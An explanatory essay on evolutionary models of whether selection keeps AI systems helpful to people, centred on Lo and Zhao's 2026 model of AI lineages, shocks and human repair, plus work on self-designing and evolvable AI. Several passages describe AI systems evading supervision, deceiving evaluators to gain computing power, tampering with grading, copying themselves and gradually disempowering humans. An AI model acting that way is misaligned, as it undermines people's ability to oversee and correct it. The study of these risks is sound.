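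Sharing can still benefit agents that only want to grow, because it protects them from bad luck. Suppose that each season an agent's wealth either triples or shrinks to 40%, with equal chances. Over ten typical seasons, it grows about 2.5-fold. If two such agents have independent luck and divide their combined wealth equally after every season, each grows about 22-fold. But they would have no reason to offer this deal to someone much weaker, since an agent with a thousand star systems can already withstand losing a few of them.

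## A model of when selection keeps AI useful to people (2026)

A powerful agent might still help a much weaker one that can repair it after a failure. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, published a model in which people do the repairs. Butler had suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they need them. Lo and Zhao worked out when natural selection would reward such kindness, and found that it doesn't always do so when machines need people.

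Their model follows competing AI lineages. A lineage is a family of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure, so developers copy or replace them together. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more copies. An aligned instance gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as improving public health or maintaining infrastructure. Lo and Zhao define alignment by this behaviour alone and assume nothing about the AI's motives.

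The instances of a lineage have so much in common that one failure, such as a flaw in the shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown, can hit them all. That can be a large number of instances, since OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After such a failure, the instances need help to survive and multiply, and people prefer to restore the ones that helped them.

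### Why a mixture grows fastest

Suppose shocks happen in 10% of generations. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5, because the aligned one spends a quarter of its earnings on helping people. After a shock, people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, so an aligned instance leaves 1 copy and a self-directed one leaves none.

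On average, a self-directed instance leaves 1.8 copies and an aligned one only 1.45. But a lineage made up entirely of self-directed instances dies out at the first shock. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, as it did for the two agents who shared their luck, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one whose growth has the highest average logarithm. If a share f of a lineage is aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal generation and by f in a shock. Its long-run growth rate is

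0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

Raising f increases the second term at a rate of 0.1/f and reduces the first at a rate of 0.45/(2 − 0.5f). The two rates are equal when f is 0.4, so selection favours a lineage in which 40% of instances are aligned. The table shows how different lineages do over ten generations that include one shock.

| Aligned share | Copies per original instance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
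| 10% | 41 |
| 40% | 79 |
| 70% | 63 |
| 100% | 38 |

Lo and Zhao's general formula gives the same answer. If people aim their help perfectly and AI systems can't restore themselves, the favoured share is p/c, capped at 100%, where p is the chance of a shock and c is the fraction of its earnings that an aligned instance gives up. In this case, the share is 0.1/0.25, or 40%.

If shocks happened in only 1% of generations, the favoured share would be 4%. This is uncomfortable because engineers try to make failures rarer, and more reliable AI systems gain less from having people who will restore them.

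### How well people must aim their help

People will sometimes restore the wrong instances, and AI systems may learn to restore themselves. Let s be the chance that people restore an aligned instance, and 1 − s the chance that they restore a self-directed one by mistake. Let a be a lineage's ability to restore its own instances, as a fraction of what people provide. The favoured share is then

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

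or zero if this is negative. In the example, with no self-repair, the share falls from 40% to about 29% when people are right 90% of the time, and to 10% when they are right 80% of the time. Below about 76%, selection favours no alignment at all. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so people have to do much better than chance.

Self-repair has a similar effect. If people aim perfectly, the share falls to 22% when a is 0.2 and to zero when a reaches about 0.44. At that threshold, if an aligned instance leaves one copy after a shock, 0.31 of that copy comes from the lineage's own repairs and 0.69 from people. A self-directed instance gets the same 0.31 without helping anyone. Above the threshold, the extra help from people doesn't make up for what an aligned instance gives up to get it.

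The thresholds can be even stricter. In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, shocks happen in 2% of generations and alignment takes 10% of earnings. Alignment then disappears once a lineage can do about a fifth as much repair as people can, however accurately people aim.

The formula doesn't include general human prosperity. If aligned AI makes people richer and they build more data centres that all AI lineages can use, self-directed lineages benefit too, without giving anything up. This weakens the hope that AI would look after us because a thriving human economy is good for AI. Selection favours helpfulness only if the helpful lineage gets more in return than its rivals do.

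People can also arrange this in normal times, by giving helpful systems extra money, data or hardware. In the example, perfectly targeted rewards worth 10% of a self-directed instance's earnings raise the favoured share from 40% to 67%. Rewards worth 25% fully make up for what an instance loses by helping, and selection then favours full alignment however rare shocks are. An AI that sells a useful service is already in this position, because its customers pay for the service. The difficult cases are benefits that nobody pays for, such as protecting bystanders.

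The favoured mixture also requires instances of the same lineage to act independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, mixing can't protect the lineage, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, selection then favours full alignment only while self-repair is below about 8% of what people provide, instead of 44%. Since copies of one model often behave alike, the 8% threshold may be more realistic.

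### How people's help could lose its value

A lineage might invest in its own repairs instead of earning people's help. In the example, an aligned instance gives up 25% of its earnings and gets one restored copy after a shock, so each 1% buys 0.04 copies. If 1% spent on backup systems buys more than that, selection favours backup systems. The lineage then spends on backups the 10% of its total earnings that it had spent on helping people. In the model, the favoured aligned share drops straight to zero, so people wouldn't get a gradual decline as a warning.

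Growth alone can have the same effect. Suppose people can restore 1,000 copies in total after each shock, and a lineage can restore a tenth of its instances by itself. Selection then favours an aligned share of 31% with 1,000 instances and 22% with 2,000. Above about 4,400 instances, the favoured share is zero because each instance's portion of human help is so small. The AI population could keep growing without that help. In the example, even a fully self-directed lineage that can restore only 1% of its instances after a shock grows by about 18% per generation in the long run.

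But this argument applies only to help that has to be shared out, such as engineers' time or spare hardware. It doesn't apply to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

People might also stop directing their help to the AI systems that have been useful. Finding out which systems those are takes effort, and everyone benefits when somebody else does it. Lo and Zhao compare people who make this effort with people who help at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who help at random have slightly more descendants, and eventually nobody checks which systems have been useful.

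In the example, if checkers are always right, at least 53% of people must check before selection favours any alignment. When 75% check, selection favours a 25% share of aligned behaviour. Suppose checkers receive a private benefit that makes checking worthwhile only if at least a quarter of AI behaviour is aligned. If AI's influence stays constant, checking then spreads when more than 75% of people already do it and dies out when fewer do.

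This is the least convincing part of the model if taken literally. People don't need to evolve a habit of checking, because a government can tax everyone and hire inspectors, as it does for food safety. Lo and Zhao accept that human responses depend on institutions and collective decisions. But governments could face the same difficulty if each hoped that another would pay for the inspectors.

### When some alignment is too little

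AI systems could go on helping people and still drive them to extinction. Lo and Zhao describe the human population with a short equation:

human growth = growth without AI + AI's influence × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

AI's influence increases as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If it can increase without limit, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share f is greater than

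harm / (benefit + harm)

If self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good, more than half of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive. If aligned activity does three times as much good as self-directed activity does harm, a quarter is enough. Selection favours the share of aligned activity that makes AI grow fastest, which may have little to do with the share people need. In the example, the favoured share is 31% for a lineage with a tenth of people's repair ability, so people would survive if a quarter is enough but die out if more than half is needed.

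In the case where a quarter is enough, people survive only if a lineage's ability to repair itself stays below about 17% of what they provide. But some alignment lasts until that ability reaches 44%. Between those two levels, AI systems would keep providing useful services while the human population shrank towards zero.

The outcome is different if AI systems can't restore themselves at all. A shrinking human population can't repair them, so later shocks reduce the number of AI systems, and people recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the two populations rise and fall in turn.

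If AI can restore itself and a larger human population can repair more, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in their shocks. In 52% of them, humans multiplied quickly enough within ten human generations to push alignment above the level they needed. One of these runs had five shocks in the first human generation. A run that humans lost had only one in that time, so AI became dominant before people could help enough to matter.

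Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions, all with AI systems that can't restore themselves. In only 2.4% of them did the favoured share exceed the share people needed when AI's influence had no limit. Making any one of four assumptions more favourable raised this figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%. Rewards in normal times worth 20% of earnings raised it to 36.4%. These results suggest that steady rewards may do more than repairs after a disaster, but the percentages aren't probabilities, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration.

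The human equation is a reduced form, meaning that it assigns numbers to benefit and harm without explaining where they come from. The model contains no wages, food prices or land ownership, so it can't show that self-directed AI would reduce the human population. It assumes this and works out what follows. It also counts people but doesn't measure how well their lives go, or whether the AI systems' own lives have value. Human extinction in the model would therefore mean the loss of everything valuable only if the remaining AI systems had nothing worth having.

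### Restrictions and slow change

People can also restrict AI systems directly, for example by withholding computing power from those that seem self-directed. In the model, moderate penalties can make it worthwhile for a system to be genuinely helpful. But evaluators make mistakes, and very harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful or that avoid supervision. If people later lift the restrictions, the share of aligned systems gradually falls unless people's help and rewards still favour them.

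To control AI, people also need to be able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours keeping this ability in proportion to how often AI fails. If AI rarely fails, few people keep this ability, which is another route to the loss of control that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

Such changes can be slow. In the example, if a lineage with the best aligned share, 40%, started at a thousandth of the size of a fully aligned rival, it would need at least 95 generations on average to catch up, or between 24 and 95 years. Against a rival with an aligned share of 30%, it would need about 1,700 generations. AI systems could therefore look well aligned long after conditions stopped favouring alignment. Lo and Zhao usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately, which they list as a limit of the model.

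These figures could also underestimate how fast evolution happens. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares ordinary selection with two faster kinds of evolution. In one, AI systems pass on improvements they have acquired. In the other, they generate several variants and search for better ones. The best number of variants depends on how hard the problem is, how well the AI learns and how many resources the search uses.

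### When AI systems design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London studies systems that redesign themselves so thoroughly that a successor may have little in common with its parent. He represents their evolution as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier design. In his model, people still allocate the computing power.

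As in Lo and Zhao's model, long-run growth matters more than immediate success. Suppose one design leaves two successors, but each of them, and each of their descendants, leaves only one. In a rival line, each design leaves 1.5 successors on average. After ten generations, the first line has two designs and the rival line has about 58.

Fitness may not rise in this model, because a system may design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every system has at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy produces only copies like itself, so its descendants keep the fitness it has reached.

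However, high fitness might not keep people safe, because one badly misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others were as fit as possible. If systems can gain computing power by deceiving evaluators, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks, without relying on human judgement.

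This advice is difficult to combine with Lo and Zhao's. Their mechanism works only if people can tell which systems have really helped them, and people usually can't tell that from a score on a computing task. The score may not be objective either, since agents can tamper with the grading system, as the OpenAI agents did. Harris's model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems communicate with each other or try to adapt their designs to what people do.

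Müller and colleagues discuss what they call evolvable AI, meaning systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their reply to the comparison with dogs and farm animals, which is that people bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which makes deception and escape easier. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people's accuracy could fall as AI systems improve, unless evaluation methods improve just as quickly.

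Müller and colleagues also expect any imperfect control to select strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They give the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects, as an example of a danger that doesn't require intelligence.

### Could people and AI become one unit?

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers a closer relationship, in which people and AI might come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the pair as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that led to complex cells.

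For this to happen, children would have to inherit their parents' relationship with AI. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that parents could pass it on by copying the algorithms on their own AI devices to their children's.

Such inheritance could solve the free-rider problem in Lo and Zhao's model. If an AI passed only from parents to children, it could spread only when the family had descendants, so selection would favour helping the family even if nobody checked. But today a company usually sells the same model to millions of unrelated people, so one family's fortunes barely affect the model's success. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) adds that human–AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, none of which happens with a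 phone assistant that the next update replaces for everyone.

A merger might not preserve what people value either. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy", although they produced more stable forms. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that even if people and AI became a single unit of evolution, they would need further organisation to become a single mind.

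### How today's AI systems compare

AI systems already vary, copy and compete in a loose sense, as Hendrycks argued. Some new models learn from an older model's output, and lineages of models compete for computing power, money and attention. Boudry notes that developers also improve prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection, which he counts as domestication.

The tests in which AI systems copied themselves show that such systems could take over part of this process. Müller and colleagues think the stakes justify regulation before anyone is certain of the danger. Rana and Singh propose assessing the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve, because an ordinary test of the model could miss that ability.

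AI systems depend on people today. They can't run chip factories or power stations by themselves, so they still have little ability to recover from a serious failure without human help. This is the favourable part of the comparison with Lo and Zhao's model.

The repair mechanism is harder to find. Lo and Zhao know of no failure records from which to estimate how often a shock wipes out every instance that people don't restore. When a data centre comes back after an outage, its operators have little reason to check which instances were helpful before restarting them. So within a lineage, people help instances almost at random, and in the model random help doesn't favour any particular alignment.

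Customers choose between lineages, so the main pressure on AI to be useful probably comes from what customers pay in normal times. That pressure favours whatever buyers want, including products that harm other people. To reward wider benefits, somebody would have to measure and pay for them. Lo and Zhao advise building institutions to do this while AI systems still need people to keep them running.
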